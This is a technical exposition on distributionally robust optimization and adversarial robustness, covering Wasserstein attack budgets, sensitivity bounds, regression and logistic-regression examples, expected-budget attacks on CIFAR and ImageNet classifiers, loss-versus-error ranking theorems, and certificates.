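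If εᵖ grows by a small amount, the worst-case loss grows by about γ times that amount. For the error loss with threshold t, γ equals 1/tᵖ. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) relies on this relationship between budget and loss. It also relies on the worst-case loss being a concave function of the budget, meaning that each additional unit of budget adds no more loss than the one before. The function is concave because the adversary can mix two attacks, applying one to half of every input's probability and the other to the remaining half. The mixture uses the average of the two budgets and causes the average of the two losses, so the worst-case loss at the average budget is at least that average loss.

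Sinha and colleagues fix γ and let the amount of movement follow from it. The adversary maximises the average loss minus γ times the average movement, measured as in the budget, and the result is the average of the square bracket alone. They use it both as a training objective and to certify trained models. The drawback is that the ε corresponding to a chosen γ is known only after computing the attack, and a small change in γ can change ε sharply. Take the earlier case in which every input lies exactly 0.1 from an error, with p = 1. Each error adds 1 to the loss and 0.1γ to the penalty. With γ above 10 the adversary does nothing, and with γ below 10 it turns every input into an error. A mean budget of 0.08 allows errors on 80% of inputs, but at the corresponding γ of 10, the adversary's objective has the same value whether it causes errors on 80% of inputs, none or all.

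The penalty can make the search for each x′ much easier. Suppose the distortion is squared Euclidean distance and the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most L as the input moves. The penalty adds downward curvature of 2γ, so if γ exceeds L/2, the penalised loss has a single peak, and gradient ascent from the original input finds it. Sinha and colleagues build their method on this observation. The method needs a smooth network and covers only fairly small budgets, because a large γ keeps the perturbations small. They prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for deep networks with ReLU activations, which are not smooth because they replace negative values with zero. This means that no efficient method is known for those networks.

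### What small budgets buy

If ε is small, the adversary mostly stays where the loss is close to linear. Let g be the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of distance from an input. Moving the input a short distance m in the best direction raises its loss by about gm. If distance is the Euclidean norm of the perturbation, g is the Euclidean norm of the loss's gradient. If distance is the largest change to any pixel, g is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because the adversary can change every pixel by that amount at once.

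Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, prove that for any p strictly between 1 and ∞

V(ε) ≈ V(0) + ε × (average of g^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The error in this approximation shrinks faster than ε. The factor multiplying ε is the rate at which loss rises with the budget. For the root-mean-square budget, q is 2 and the rate is the root mean square of the gradient sizes. Bai and colleagues restate the result for classifiers and include the hard budget, for which q is 1 and the rate is the average gradient size. As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit and the rate approaches the largest gradient size in the data.

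The formula for the root-mean-square budget follows from duality. An input with gradient size g contributes the maximum over m of gm − γm², which is g²/(4γ), reached at m = g/(2γ). We then minimise γε² + (average of g²)/(4γ) over γ. The best γ is the root mean square of g, divided by 2ε, and the resulting minimum is ε times the root mean square of g. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* does the same calculation for general p.

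Suppose that 90% of inputs have gradient size 0.1 and the other 10% have gradient size 2. Under a hard budget, loss rises at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29. Under a root-mean-square budget, the rate is the square root of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.64. The adversary achieves this by moving an input of gradient size g by

ε × (g/rate)^(q − 1),

a formula that Bai and colleagues turn into an attack on image classifiers. The table shows the moves for several orders.

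| Order p | q | Rate | Move where g = 0.1 | Move where g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (hard budget) | 1 | 0.29 | ε | ε |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.63ε | 1.71ε |
| 2 (root-mean-square budget) | 2 | 0.64 | 0.16ε | 3.13ε |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.01ε | 4.64ε |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1.62 | almost 0 | 8.11ε |
| limit as p falls to 1 | ∞ | 2.00 | 0 | 10ε |

The root-mean-square adversary moves inputs by 0.45ε on average, less than half as far as the hard-budget adversary, yet it raises the loss 2.2 times as fast. It moves 90% of inputs less than the hard-budget adversary does, because moving them raises the loss little.

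If every input had the same gradient size, the rate would equal that size for every order in the table, and every adversary would move every input by exactly ε. For smooth losses and small budgets, the gap therefore comes entirely from differences in gradient size between inputs. For p = 2, the square of the root-mean-square rate equals the square of the hard rate plus the variance of the gradient sizes, which in the example is 0.64² = 0.29² + 0.57². With the error loss, the gap does not come only from differences between inputs, because moving an input halfway to an error does not increase the loss, whereas with a smooth loss half a move increases it by about half as much as a full one.

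The gap is widest when only a few inputs have non-negligible gradients. If a share s of inputs have gradients of equal size and the rest have zero gradient, an adversary with an expected budget of order p can raise the loss s^(−1/p) times as fast as one with a hard budget. For s = 1% and p = 2, that is ten times as fast. A classifier trained with cross-entropy can come close to this pattern because its loss is almost flat around images that it labels correctly with high confidence.

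Bartl and colleagues give a financial example with the same structure. A call option pays the amount by which a share's final price exceeds an agreed level, or nothing if it doesn't. Measured in units of today's share price, the payoff has gradient 1 in outcomes where the option pays and 0 elsewhere. If the option pays in 10% of outcomes, the expected payoff rises at a rate of 0.1 under a hard budget and √0.1, or about 0.32, under a root-mean-square budget. Pricing theory also requires the altered distribution to keep the same average share price. With that restriction, their formula for the root-mean-square budget gives √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3.

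The theorem also allows for a defender who readjusts the model to suit the adversary. To first order, readjusting is no better than keeping the model that has the lowest loss when there is no attack. If several models tie for the lowest loss, the defender should choose the one with the lowest rate.

How small does ε have to be? For the root-mean-square budget, a simple bound follows from the limit L on how fast the gradient changes. An input that moves by m gains at most gm + Lm²/2, and averaging over the inputs gives

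V(ε) ≤ V(0) + ε × (root mean square of g) + Lε²/2.

*Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) proves a general version, with terms for higher derivatives when p is larger. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) gives lower bounds of the same form, but with the correction subtracted. The approximation is therefore good when Lε is small compared with typical gradient sizes. A confident classifier may not meet this condition at modest budgets, because its gradients are tiny at the original images and much larger near the decision boundary.

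Second-order terms can also be the leading ones. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026), by Fiechtner and Blanchet, finds this in a version of the problem that minimises regret, where the first-order term vanishes at the model with the lowest average loss on the data.

Bartl and colleagues leave out p = 1 because gradients at the data don't determine the rate in that case. Under a mean budget, each extra unit of distance uses the same amount of the budget, however far an input has already moved. The adversary can therefore move a tiny share of probability to a distant region where the loss is steeper, even if ε is very small. On a finite data set, the rate under a mean budget is the largest ratio of added loss to distance over all inputs and all possible moves. In the example above, this rate is 2 if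 no move raises the loss by more than 2 per unit of distance, and higher otherwise.

The simplest general bound on that ratio is the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the loss. The bound is exact when the loss reaches its steepest slope at infinity, as *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) assumes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) studies how the result depends on where the loss is steepest.

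### When the worst case is infinite

The same freedom to make very long moves can remove any limit on the damage. Suppose the adversary moves a share of the data by a distance D and leaves the rest in place. An expected budget of order p allows that share to be (ε/D)ᵖ. If the loss at distance D is roughly Dᵏ, the average loss rises by about

(ε/D)ᵖ × Dᵏ = εᵖ × D^(k − p).

When k is larger than p, the gain grows without limit as D increases, even though the share of data that moves shrinks towards zero. When k is smaller than p, very long moves waste the budget. At k = p, the gain from very long moves levels off at about εᵖ.

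If the loss grows faster than distance to the power p, the penalised maximum in the duality formula is infinite for every value of the penalty multiplier. Blanchet and Murthy note that if this happens at inputs with positive probability, V(ε) is infinite for every positive ε. They suggest using this as a guide when choosing how to measure movement. In Gao and Kleywegt's work, whether a worst-case distribution exists also depends on how fast the loss grows. Bartl and colleagues assume that the gradient of the loss grows no faster than the size of the input to the power p − 1, so the loss grows no faster than the p-th power.

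A hard budget avoids the problem because no input can move further than ε. A bounded set of inputs also avoids it. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, no image can move further than 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, and a continuous loss stays finite. But a mean budget of 8/255 still lets the adversary move about 3.1% of the images by the full distance of 1, if those images have room to move that far.

### Squared-error regression

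A linear regression model predicts a number y from an input x by computing w·x, where w is a list of weights. The residual r is y − w·x and the loss is r². The adversary can change x but not y. A move of length m changes the prediction by at most m‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. This norm is the Euclidean length of w when we measure moves by Euclidean length, and the sum of the absolute weights when we measure them by the largest change to any one entry of x. Suppose that inputs can take any real values, ‖w‖\* = 1, ε = 0.5, and the residuals follow a standard normal distribution, so the average loss without an attack is 1.

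Under a hard budget, the adversary pushes every residual 0.5 further from zero. The average loss becomes the average of (|r| + 0.5)², which is

1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.798 + 0.25 ≈ 2.05,

since the average absolute value of a standard normal variable is about 0.798.

Under the root-mean-square budget, the penalised loss of one input is (|r| + m)² − γm². For γ above 1, its maximum is γr²/(γ − 1), reached at m = |r|/(γ − 1). For γ of 1 or below, it has no maximum. By the duality formula, the worst-case loss is the minimum of 0.25γ + γ/(γ − 1) over γ > 1, which is 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25 at γ = 3. The adversary then moves each input by half its residual, so every residual grows by 50%.

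Under a mean budget, the adversary can move 1% of the inputs by 50 each. Even if it picks them at random, the average loss rises to about 26.8. Moving 0.01% of the inputs by 5,000 each raises it to about 2,502. The worst-case average loss is infinite because squared error grows with the square of the distance, while the budget limits only the mean distance. It is also infinite if the budget instead limits the mean of the distance raised to any other power below 2.

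The difference between 2.05 and 2.25 comes entirely from differences between inputs. If every residual had size 1, the average loss without an attack would still be 1, and both adversaries would move every input by 0.5 and reach 2.25. With normal residuals, the hard-budget adversary moves inputs with small residuals as far as the rest, even though the loss is nearly flat there. The mean budget allows infinite average loss in either case, so variation between inputs cannot explain that result.

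The gap between hard and expected budgets disappears when the loss is the absolute error |r|, because |r| rises by 1 for each unit that a residual moves away from zero, wherever it starts. With ‖w‖\* = 1, every adversary therefore adds exactly ε to the average absolute error, whatever the order of the budget and however the residuals vary. The Huber loss equals half the squared residual up to a threshold and continues beyond it as a straight line with a slope equal to the threshold. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) shows that a mean budget adds exactly ε × threshold × ‖w‖\* to the average Huber loss.

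These results connect adversaries to regularisation, the standard practice of adding a penalty for large weights so that a model does not fit the accidents of its training data. For general weights, the worst-case squared error under a root-mean-square budget is

(root mean square of the residuals + ε‖w‖\*)².

Bartl and colleagues credit this formula to Blanchet and co-authors. Minimising it over w is the same as minimising the root-mean-square residual plus ε‖w‖\*. If the adversary's limit applies to the largest change to any entry of x, this is the square-root LASSO, a regression method statisticians already used because it works well in practice.

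A hard budget also penalises the norm of the weights, but the size of the penalty depends on the average absolute residual. The worst-case loss is the average of r² plus 2ε‖w‖\* × (average of |r|) plus ε²‖w‖\*². The formula for the root-mean-square budget is the same, except that the root mean square of the residuals replaces the average of |r|.

Bartl and colleagues also compute how a small root-mean-square budget changes the best weights. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal scale, a budget measured in Euclidean distance shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, while one measured in the distance behind the square-root LASSO moves each weight towards zero by the same amount. Correlations between features change the direction of the shift.

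### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is a linear classifier with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. The margin of an example is z = y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to zero for large positive margins and close to a straight line for large negative margins, where it rises by about 1 for each unit the margin falls.

A hard-budget adversary can lower every margin by ε‖w‖\*, so the worst-case loss is

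average of log(1 + e^(−z + ε‖w‖\*)).

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the worst-case loss under a mean budget is instead

average of log(1 + e^(−z)) + ε‖w‖\*.

This is ordinary logistic regression with a norm penalty weighted by ε. The result assumes that the adversary cannot change labels and that inputs can take any real values.

We can check the second formula with the duality theorem. As an example moves, its loss rises at a rate that approaches ‖w‖\* but never reaches it. If the multiplier γ is below ‖w‖\*, the loss eventually rises faster than the penalty for moving, so the penalised maximum is infinite. At γ = ‖w‖\*, any move adds more to the penalty than to the loss, so every example stays in place and the average penalised loss is the loss without an attack. A larger γ only increases the term γε. The minimum is therefore at γ = ‖w‖\*, which gives the norm penalty.

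No attack reaches this worst case. At γ = ‖w‖\*, an optimal attack would have to leave every example where it is, but it would also have to use the whole budget because γ is positive. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a sequence of attacks that approaches the limit by moving a smaller and smaller share of a single training example further and further away. With 10,000 examples at margin 3, ‖w‖\* = 1 and ε = 0.5, moving one whole example by 5,000 units raises the average loss by 0.4997, against a limit of 0.5.

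A hard budget shifts the margins, which raises the loss by nearly ε‖w‖\* on a badly misclassified example and by almost nothing on one that is confidently correct. An expected budget adds a norm penalty that does not depend on the data. A hard budget therefore never raises the loss by more than the norm penalty, and it comes close only when most examples have large negative margins.

If every example has a margin of 3, with ‖w‖\* = 1 and ε = 0.5 as before, the average loss is 0.049 without an attack and 0.079 under a hard budget. It is also about 0.079 under a root-mean-square budget, because the examples are all alike and long moves use up that budget quickly. Under a mean budget it is 0.549. The gradient size is 0.047 at every example, so the rate given by Bartl and colleagues' theorem is 0.047 for every p above 1. At p = 1 the rate is 1, because the mean-budget adversary can exploit a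 steep region far from all the data even when the examples are identical.

The assumption of unbounded inputs matters because it allows these long moves. The next table keeps the examples and the mean budget of 0.5, but limits how far the adversary can move any one example. Because the loss curves upwards, the adversary does best by moving as few examples as possible, each as far as the limit allows.

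| Longest permitted move | Share of examples moved | Worst-case average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as the hard budget) | 100% | 0.079 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.088 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.256 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.396 |
| no limit | approaches 0% | approaches 0.549 |

With any finite limit, the norm penalty overstates the damage but remains a valid upper bound. The exact problem also becomes harder to solve. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe distributionally robust logistic regression on a bounded set of inputs as intractable in general, though a decomposition algorithm can still solve it efficiently.

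The same authors object to the other assumption, that labels never change. They argue that ordinary regularisation implicitly treats every recorded label as exact, which they consider untenable in most applications, and they offer a version in which the adversary can flip a label at a finite cost. Their objection is stronger when the concern is mistakes in the data than when an adversary alters photographs after training, because altering a photograph does not change its correct label.

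The match between a mean budget and a norm penalty depends on the model being linear. Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, note that for general losses the adversary's effect on training is implicit and cannot be written as an equivalent penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* makes the same point about models without a fixed set of parameters. For a neural network, the steepest slope of the loss still gives an upper bound on how much loss a mean budget can add, but the slope is hard to compute and the bound may be far above the true worst case.

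## Attack algorithms and the damage they measure

The smallest change that makes a neural network misclassify an input is hard to compute exactly, so researchers estimate the damage by attacking the network and counting how many altered inputs it still classifies correctly. Because an attack can miss errors, the accuracies under attack reported below are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

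### One image at a time, or all together

The standard hard-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly moves an image a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step takes the image more than ε from the original, the attack moves it back within that distance. With the ℓ∞ norm, each step shifts every pixel value up or down by the same amount, and the correction clips any value that has changed by more than ε. The attack on one image doesn't affect the others, so a researcher can attack them in any order or on separate machines. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, combines two variants of PGD with an attack that looks for small perturbations and one that searches at random.

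An expected-budget attack must also set how far to move each image. Moving one image by 10/255 may be worthwhile if the rest of the test set is hard to attack, but it is wasteful if many other images would be misclassified after a move of 2/255. Bai and colleagues note that earlier papers used a distributional adversary to motivate their training methods but tested the trained networks with hard-budget attacks. They believed their 2023 attack was the first to use an expected budget.

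### The scaled-gradient attack

The attack moves the whole test set in rounds. Each round begins by computing the gradient size g at every image and the rate from the sensitivity theorem. It then moves each image in its direction of fastest increase by the distance given in the previous section, with a step size α in place of ε:

α × (g/rate)^(q − 1).

Under a root-mean-square budget, q is 2 and the step is proportional to the gradient. Under a hard budget, q is 1, so every step has length α and the method reduces to ordinary PGD.

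The round ends with a projection onto the shared budget. If the root-mean-square distance d between the altered images and their originals exceeds ε, the attack multiplies every perturbation by ε/d. Strictly, d should be computed from the matching between the two sets of images that minimizes it, but Bai and colleagues found that matching too slow to compute and paired each image with its own altered copy. The distance under this pairing is never less than the minimum, so the attack stays within its budget, though it may leave some of it unused.

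For example, suppose four images have gradient sizes 0, 1, 2 and 2. Their root mean square is 1.5, so the steps are 0, 0.67α, 1.33α and 1.33α. After several rounds the images have moved by 0, 2, 4 and 4, a root-mean-square distance of 3. If the budget is 2, the projection multiplies each perturbation by 2/3, giving 0, 1.33, 2.67 and 2.67.

Suppose that the model already misclassifies the first image, and that the other three are moving straight towards errors at distances 1.8, 2.5 and 3.5. All three had become errors before the projection, but only the third image remains an error afterwards, so the model gets two of the four wrong. Attacking the images with the nearest errors first would have used the same budget to turn the second and third images into errors and to move 53% of the fourth one's probability, for an error rate of 88%. Later rounds may recover some of this loss, but the attack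 has no step that compares how much budget each error requires.

### Wasting the budget on images already wrong

The choice of loss matters more for this attack than for PGD. With cross-entropy, the gradient is largest where the model is most wrong. In a problem with two labels, the loss changes with the margin at a rate equal to the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. That rate is 0.95 for an image whose correct label gets 5%, and 0.05 for one whose correct label gets 95%. If the margin responds equally to changes in both images, the attack moves the misclassified image 19 times as far. Because the budget counts squared distances, this image uses 361 times as much of it and adds no errors. Under a hard budget, the same move wouldn't weaken the attack, because one image can't use another's allowance.

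Bai and colleagues began with another common loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It is the highest score among the incorrect labels minus the correct label's score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. The loss is negative for correctly classified images. For misclassified images it is positive and has no upper limit, which may be why the attack uses so much of its budget on them. Bai and colleagues' rectified version keeps the loss for correctly classified images and sets it to zero for misclassified ones. The misclassified images then have zero gradient, so the attack stops changing them.

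The attack was tested on CIFAR-10, with 50 rounds, against leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Budget and attack | ℓ∞ norm, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2 norm, ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Root-mean-square, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Root-mean-square, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
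| Root-mean-square, rectified DLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

A root-mean-square budget allows every hard-budget attack of the same size, so the true average in the ℓ∞ column cannot exceed 57.66% for any root-mean-square budget of 8/255. The figures of 61.32% and 79.00% are above this limit only because those attacks failed. Someone who ran only the DLR version might have concluded that the shared budget made the adversary weaker.

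Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026) later address the same waste under a mean budget in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*. They also find that maximising the plain loss favours raising it further on examples the model already misclassifies. They keep the loss unchanged, but describe each perturbation as a plan for moving pixel mass within the image and add an entropy term on that plan to discourage attacks that mainly do this. Their algorithm alternates between replacing part of the problem with a linear approximation and updating the plans by repeated rescaling. When it converges, the result satisfies the usual conditions for an optimum but may not be the best solution.

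Bertolace and colleagues report that their algorithm produces stronger attacks than the fast gradient sign method on synthetic data and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, especially when the budget is small. The fast gradient sign method is a one-step hard-budget attack, so it is a weak baseline. These results don't show how the algorithm would compare with other expected-budget attacks on large networks.

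### Searching first and allocating afterwards

Le and colleagues first posted their attack in October 2025 and have since revised it. The attack searches for errors near each image without regard to the budget, then selects which of those errors to use. The 2023 attack combines these two steps.

The search starts from a correctly classified image and selects the highest-scoring wrong labels: three on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet. For each wrong label, it takes up to 16 steps of length ε/4 in the direction that most increases that label's score relative to the correct label's. It can therefore move up to 4ε from the original image, well beyond a hard budget of ε. It stops at the first misclassified point.

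That point usually lies a little past the boundary, so the attack refines it by bisection. It tests the midpoint between the last correct point and the misclassified one, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats this eight times, which leaves an interval of length ε/1024. The attack then keeps whichever rival's refined point is nearest the original image.

The second stage is the linear program described earlier. With one candidate error per image and the error loss, it reduces to the knapsack problem. A hard budget replaces the constraint on the average with a rule excluding candidates further than ε away, and the program splits into a separate choice for each image. The same search can therefore be used for all three budgets.

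Candidates can come from any attack, but those from attacks designed for hard budgets often need refining. A point at distance ε is good enough under a hard budget even if the nearest error is only ε/5 away. Under a root-mean-square budget, the squared distance counts, so the same point uses 25 times as much of the budget as necessary. Le and colleagues measured the effect of refining by adding bisection to four existing attacks. Average accuracy fell by 3 to 20 percentage points under the mean and root-mean-square budgets. Under the hard budget, it fell by at most 0.03 points for three of the attacks and by 1 to 2 points for the 2023 attack, which can return points beyond ε.

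### How far accuracy falls

The next table shows the lowest accuracies that Le and colleagues found for one ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on each data set. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000 classes. All distances use the ℓ∞ norm.

| Data set and budget | No attack | Hard | Root-mean-square | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
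| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

AutoAttack produced the hard-budget figures. The two zeros come from the two-stage method with candidates from the 2023 attack, and the other expected-budget figures come from the new search. Under the mean budget, 2.03% of CIFAR-100 images and 1.30% of ImageNet images were still classified correctly after the new search, perhaps because it stops at 4ε.

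Le and colleagues reran the 2023 attack on the CIFAR-10 network under the root-mean-square budget. It left an accuracy of 46.71%, close to the 46.58% that Bai and colleagues had reported. Accuracy fell to 31.42% when they ran the attack at both ε and 4ε, refined its errors and reallocated the budget, and to 25.19% when they also replaced its candidates with those of the new search. The first set of changes accounted for more than two thirds of the total drop. Together, the changes lowered accuracy by 10.4 points on the CIFAR-100 network and 12.6 points on the ImageNet network.

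The averages over all 18 networks show the same pattern. Those for the 2023 attack are calculated from the accuracies of the individual networks.

| Data set | Networks | 2023 attack, root-mean-square | Two-stage attack, root-mean-square | Two-stage attack, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45.56% | 29.52% | 17.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 23.24% | 9.08% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 35.10% | 17.71% | 8.84% |

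One of the ten CIFAR-10 networks has no defence and scores 0% throughout. Without it, the three averages in that row are 50.6%, 32.8% and 20.0%. The new search gave the lowest average in every case except CIFAR-100 under the mean budget. There, the lowest average was 2.43%, from candidates produced by the minimum-margin attack, a hard-budget method. Under a hard budget, the minimum-margin attack gave averages of 37.3% on CIFAR-100 and 45.2% on ImageNet.

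The stronger attack also changes what the 2023 results seemed to show about individual networks. The table below lists the five CIFAR-10 networks that appear in both papers and have figures for every column. The gap is the hard-budget accuracy minus the root-mean-square accuracy, in percentage points.

| Network | Hard (AutoAttack) | 2023 attack | Two-stage attack | Gap in 2023 | Gap now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
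| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 70.69% | 55.17% | 38.32% | 15.5 | 32.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 67.31% | 52.03% | 34.73% | 15.3 | 32.6 |
| PreActResNet-18 (2021) | 56.66% | 44.26% | 25.96% | 12.4 | 30.7 |
| ResNet-18 (2021) | 55.54% | 46.58% | 25.19% | 9.0 | 30.4 |
| PreActResNet-18 (2020) | 43.21% | 36.96% | 13.00% | 6.3 | 30.2 |

In 2023, the extra damage from sharing the budget seemed to vary between networks by a factor of more than two. Measured with the two-stage attack, it is between 30 and 33 points for all five networks, so most of the apparent variation came from how well the older attack worked on each one.

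### What the newer attack still misses

The two-stage figures are probably still too high. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the new search left 58.54% of images correct under the hard budget, while AutoAttack left 55.54%. At least 3% of the test images therefore have an error within 8/255 that the search missed, so its estimates of their distances to error are too large.

The constant-density formulas from earlier give a rough correction. If we replace the hard-budget accuracy of 58.54% with AutoAttack's 55.54%, the formulas predict accuracies of 21.3% under the root-mean-square budget and 8.4% under the mean budget, about four points below the accuracies under the best attacks so far. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that a better search would find more errors.

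Weaknesses in the search can also distort comparisons between networks. A second WideResNet-28-10 from 2023 appears to switch rank with the WideResNet-70-16 when the budget changes. Under a hard budget, the minimum-margin attack reduces its accuracy to 65.84%, compared with 70.84% for the larger network. Under a root-mean-square budget, the new search reduces its accuracy to 40.76%, compared with 38.32%. Such reversals can happen when two networks have different sets of distances to error, as we saw earlier.

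Here, though, the search is a more likely explanation. Under the hard budget, it missed errors on at least 6.3% of images for the smaller network but may have missed them on as few as 2.5% for the larger one. With candidates from the 2023 attack, the larger network has the higher accuracy under the root-mean-square budget too, at 42.80% compared with 41.55%. Merging candidates from several attacks before allocating the budget would be a fairer test, since extra candidates can only lower the measured accuracy.

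Generating candidates with AutoAttack would be slow. On the ResNet-18 networks, it took roughly 5 to 25 times as long as the new search, which took four minutes for the CIFAR-10 test set on one H100 GPU.

### Ranking models by loss or by errors

Researchers often compare models by their worst-case cross-entropy, because it is easier to optimise than the number of errors. Le and colleagues prove that this comparison can rank models incorrectly, even with the exact worst case.

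Their first theorem identifies the losses that rank models in the same order as robust error for every finite data set, budget size and pair of models. The only such losses are the error loss multiplied by a positive constant, plus an amount that may depend on the label. This excludes any loss that rewards extra confidence in a correct answer. Suppose there are two labels, and one model assigns 60% probability to the correct label on every image, while another assigns it 99.9% on 95% of images and 10% on the rest. The first model makes no errors and has an average cross-entropy of 0.51. The second is wrong on 5% of images but has an average of only 0.12. The theorem shows that worst-case losses under an adversary can disagree with robust error in the same way.

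The second theorem covers cross-entropy, DLR and several other common losses. For these losses and any positive budget, there is a data set on which a model with robust error arbitrarily close to 100% has a lower worst-case loss than a model with zero robust error.

When the budget limits the average distance to ε, the proof uses a single image with two possible labels. A low-confidence model assigns the correct label a probability of 51.2% everywhere, so no attack can cause an error and its loss is always 0.67. A high-confidence model assigns the correct label 99.9% everywhere except at one point, at distance 1.053ε from the image, where the labels tie at 50% and the tie counts as an error. The adversary can move 95% of the image's probability to that point, which makes the high-confidence model's worst-case loss 0.95 × 0.693 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 0.66. The high-confidence model therefore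 has the lower worst-case loss, even though its robust error is 95% and the low-confidence model's is 0%.

Both theorems cover every order p from 1 to ∞, so the problem isn't specific to expected budgets. Rectifying the loss doesn't solve it either. The rectified DLR loss is the same for all wrong answers, but it is still lower for correct answers with larger leads, and it satisfies the condition of the second theorem. It is useful for directing an attack, but its worst-case average isn't a reliable score for choosing between models. The two-stage attack avoids the problem because it uses the model's scores only to find candidates, and it counts errors when it allocates the budget.

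No trained network has a single isolated error point like the one in the proof, so Le and colleagues also looked for reversals among real CIFAR-10 networks. Of the eight networks they compared with the ResNet-18, one had higher accuracy under attack but also higher cross-entropy under each of the hard, root-mean-square and mean budgets. Both measurements used the same candidates, most of them just across the decision boundary, where cross-entropy is far from its maximum. An attack designed to increase cross-entropy could find larger losses and might change which network has the higher cross-entropy.

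They also produced complete reversals, in which the network with the lower loss was always wrong and the other was always right. They built each of these data sets from a single hand-picked image that one network misclassified with a lower loss than the other had when classifying it correctly. Trained networks can therefore disagree as completely as the theorem allows, but hand-picked examples don't show how often this happens on an ordinary test set.

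## What can be certified under each constraint

A certificate proves a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, or an upper bound on its worst-case loss, that holds for every permitted attack, including attacks not yet invented. Testing the model against a particular attack gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

A hard-budget certificate usually covers a single input and guarantees that the model gives the same label to every point within ε of it. Checking this guarantee does not require the correct label, so a classifier's operator could certify new inputs as they arrive. On a labelled test set, the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

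Under an expected budget, a certificate cannot give a similar guarantee for a single input. On a test set of 10,000 images, an adversary with a mean budget of ε can move one image by 10,000ε if it leaves the others alone. With a root-mean-square budget of ε, it can move that image by 100ε. A certificate can therefore bound only an average, such as the share of inputs that become errors.

Every expected-budget certificate also covers the hard budget with the same ε, because the expected budget permits every hard-budget attack. A certificate for the mean budget also covers budgets of all higher orders. Deriving an expected-budget certificate from a hard-budget one takes more work, because a hard-budget certificate at radius ε gives no protection against an adversary who moves some inputs further than ε.

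### Certificates from duality

The duality theorem gives the worst-case loss V(ε) as a minimum over penalty weights γ. Any γ gives a valid upper bound on V(ε), so a certificate does not require finding the minimum, though a badly chosen γ makes the bound loose. Sinha and colleagues use this fact to certify trained networks. The evaluator picks γ, finds the perturbation of each input that maximises the penalised loss, averages these maxima and adds γεᵖ.

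The choice of γ matters in the earlier regression example. With standard normal residuals, ‖w‖\* = 1 and a root-mean-square budget, the bound is γε² + γ/(γ − 1), while the true worst-case loss is (1 + ε)².

| Price γ | Bound at ε = 0.25 | Bound at ε = 0.5 | Bound at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| True worst case | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4.00 |

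The bound from each penalty γ is exact when the budget ε equals the root-mean-square distance that the penalised adversary moves the inputs. At γ = 3, for example, the adversary moves each input by half its residual, a root-mean-square distance of 0.5. These moves are allowed at ε = 0.5 and their average loss equals the bound, so no smaller bound could be correct. Sinha and colleagues make the same argument for networks, where the evaluator learns the matching budget only after computing the moves.

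The certificate depends on finding the worst perturbation of each input. If the search stops at a lower local maximum, the calculated bound is too small and guarantees nothing. This cannot happen if the penalty is squared Euclidean distance and γ is above L/2, where L limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. Certifying a test set then takes about as much computation as attacking it. Sinha and colleagues used 15 gradient steps per input.

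This condition also limits which budgets the method can certify tightly. If the penalty γ had to be at least 3 in the regression example, the best bound at ε = 1 would be 4.50, compared with a true value of 4.00, and the gap would grow at larger budgets. Sinha and colleagues therefore claim guarantees only for small to moderate budgets and describe their method as a heuristic when γ is small.

Networks with ReLU activations violate the condition for every γ, because their gradients jump and no finite L exists. Suppose the loss along some direction is max(0, u), where u is the position, and the original input is at u = −0.1. The gradient there is zero, so gradient ascent doesn't move and returns a penalised loss of 0. But with γ = 1, moving by 0.5 gives a loss of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.25, so the true maximum is at least 0.15. The same problem occurs at any finite γ for inputs less than 1/(4γ)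 below the kink at u = 0.

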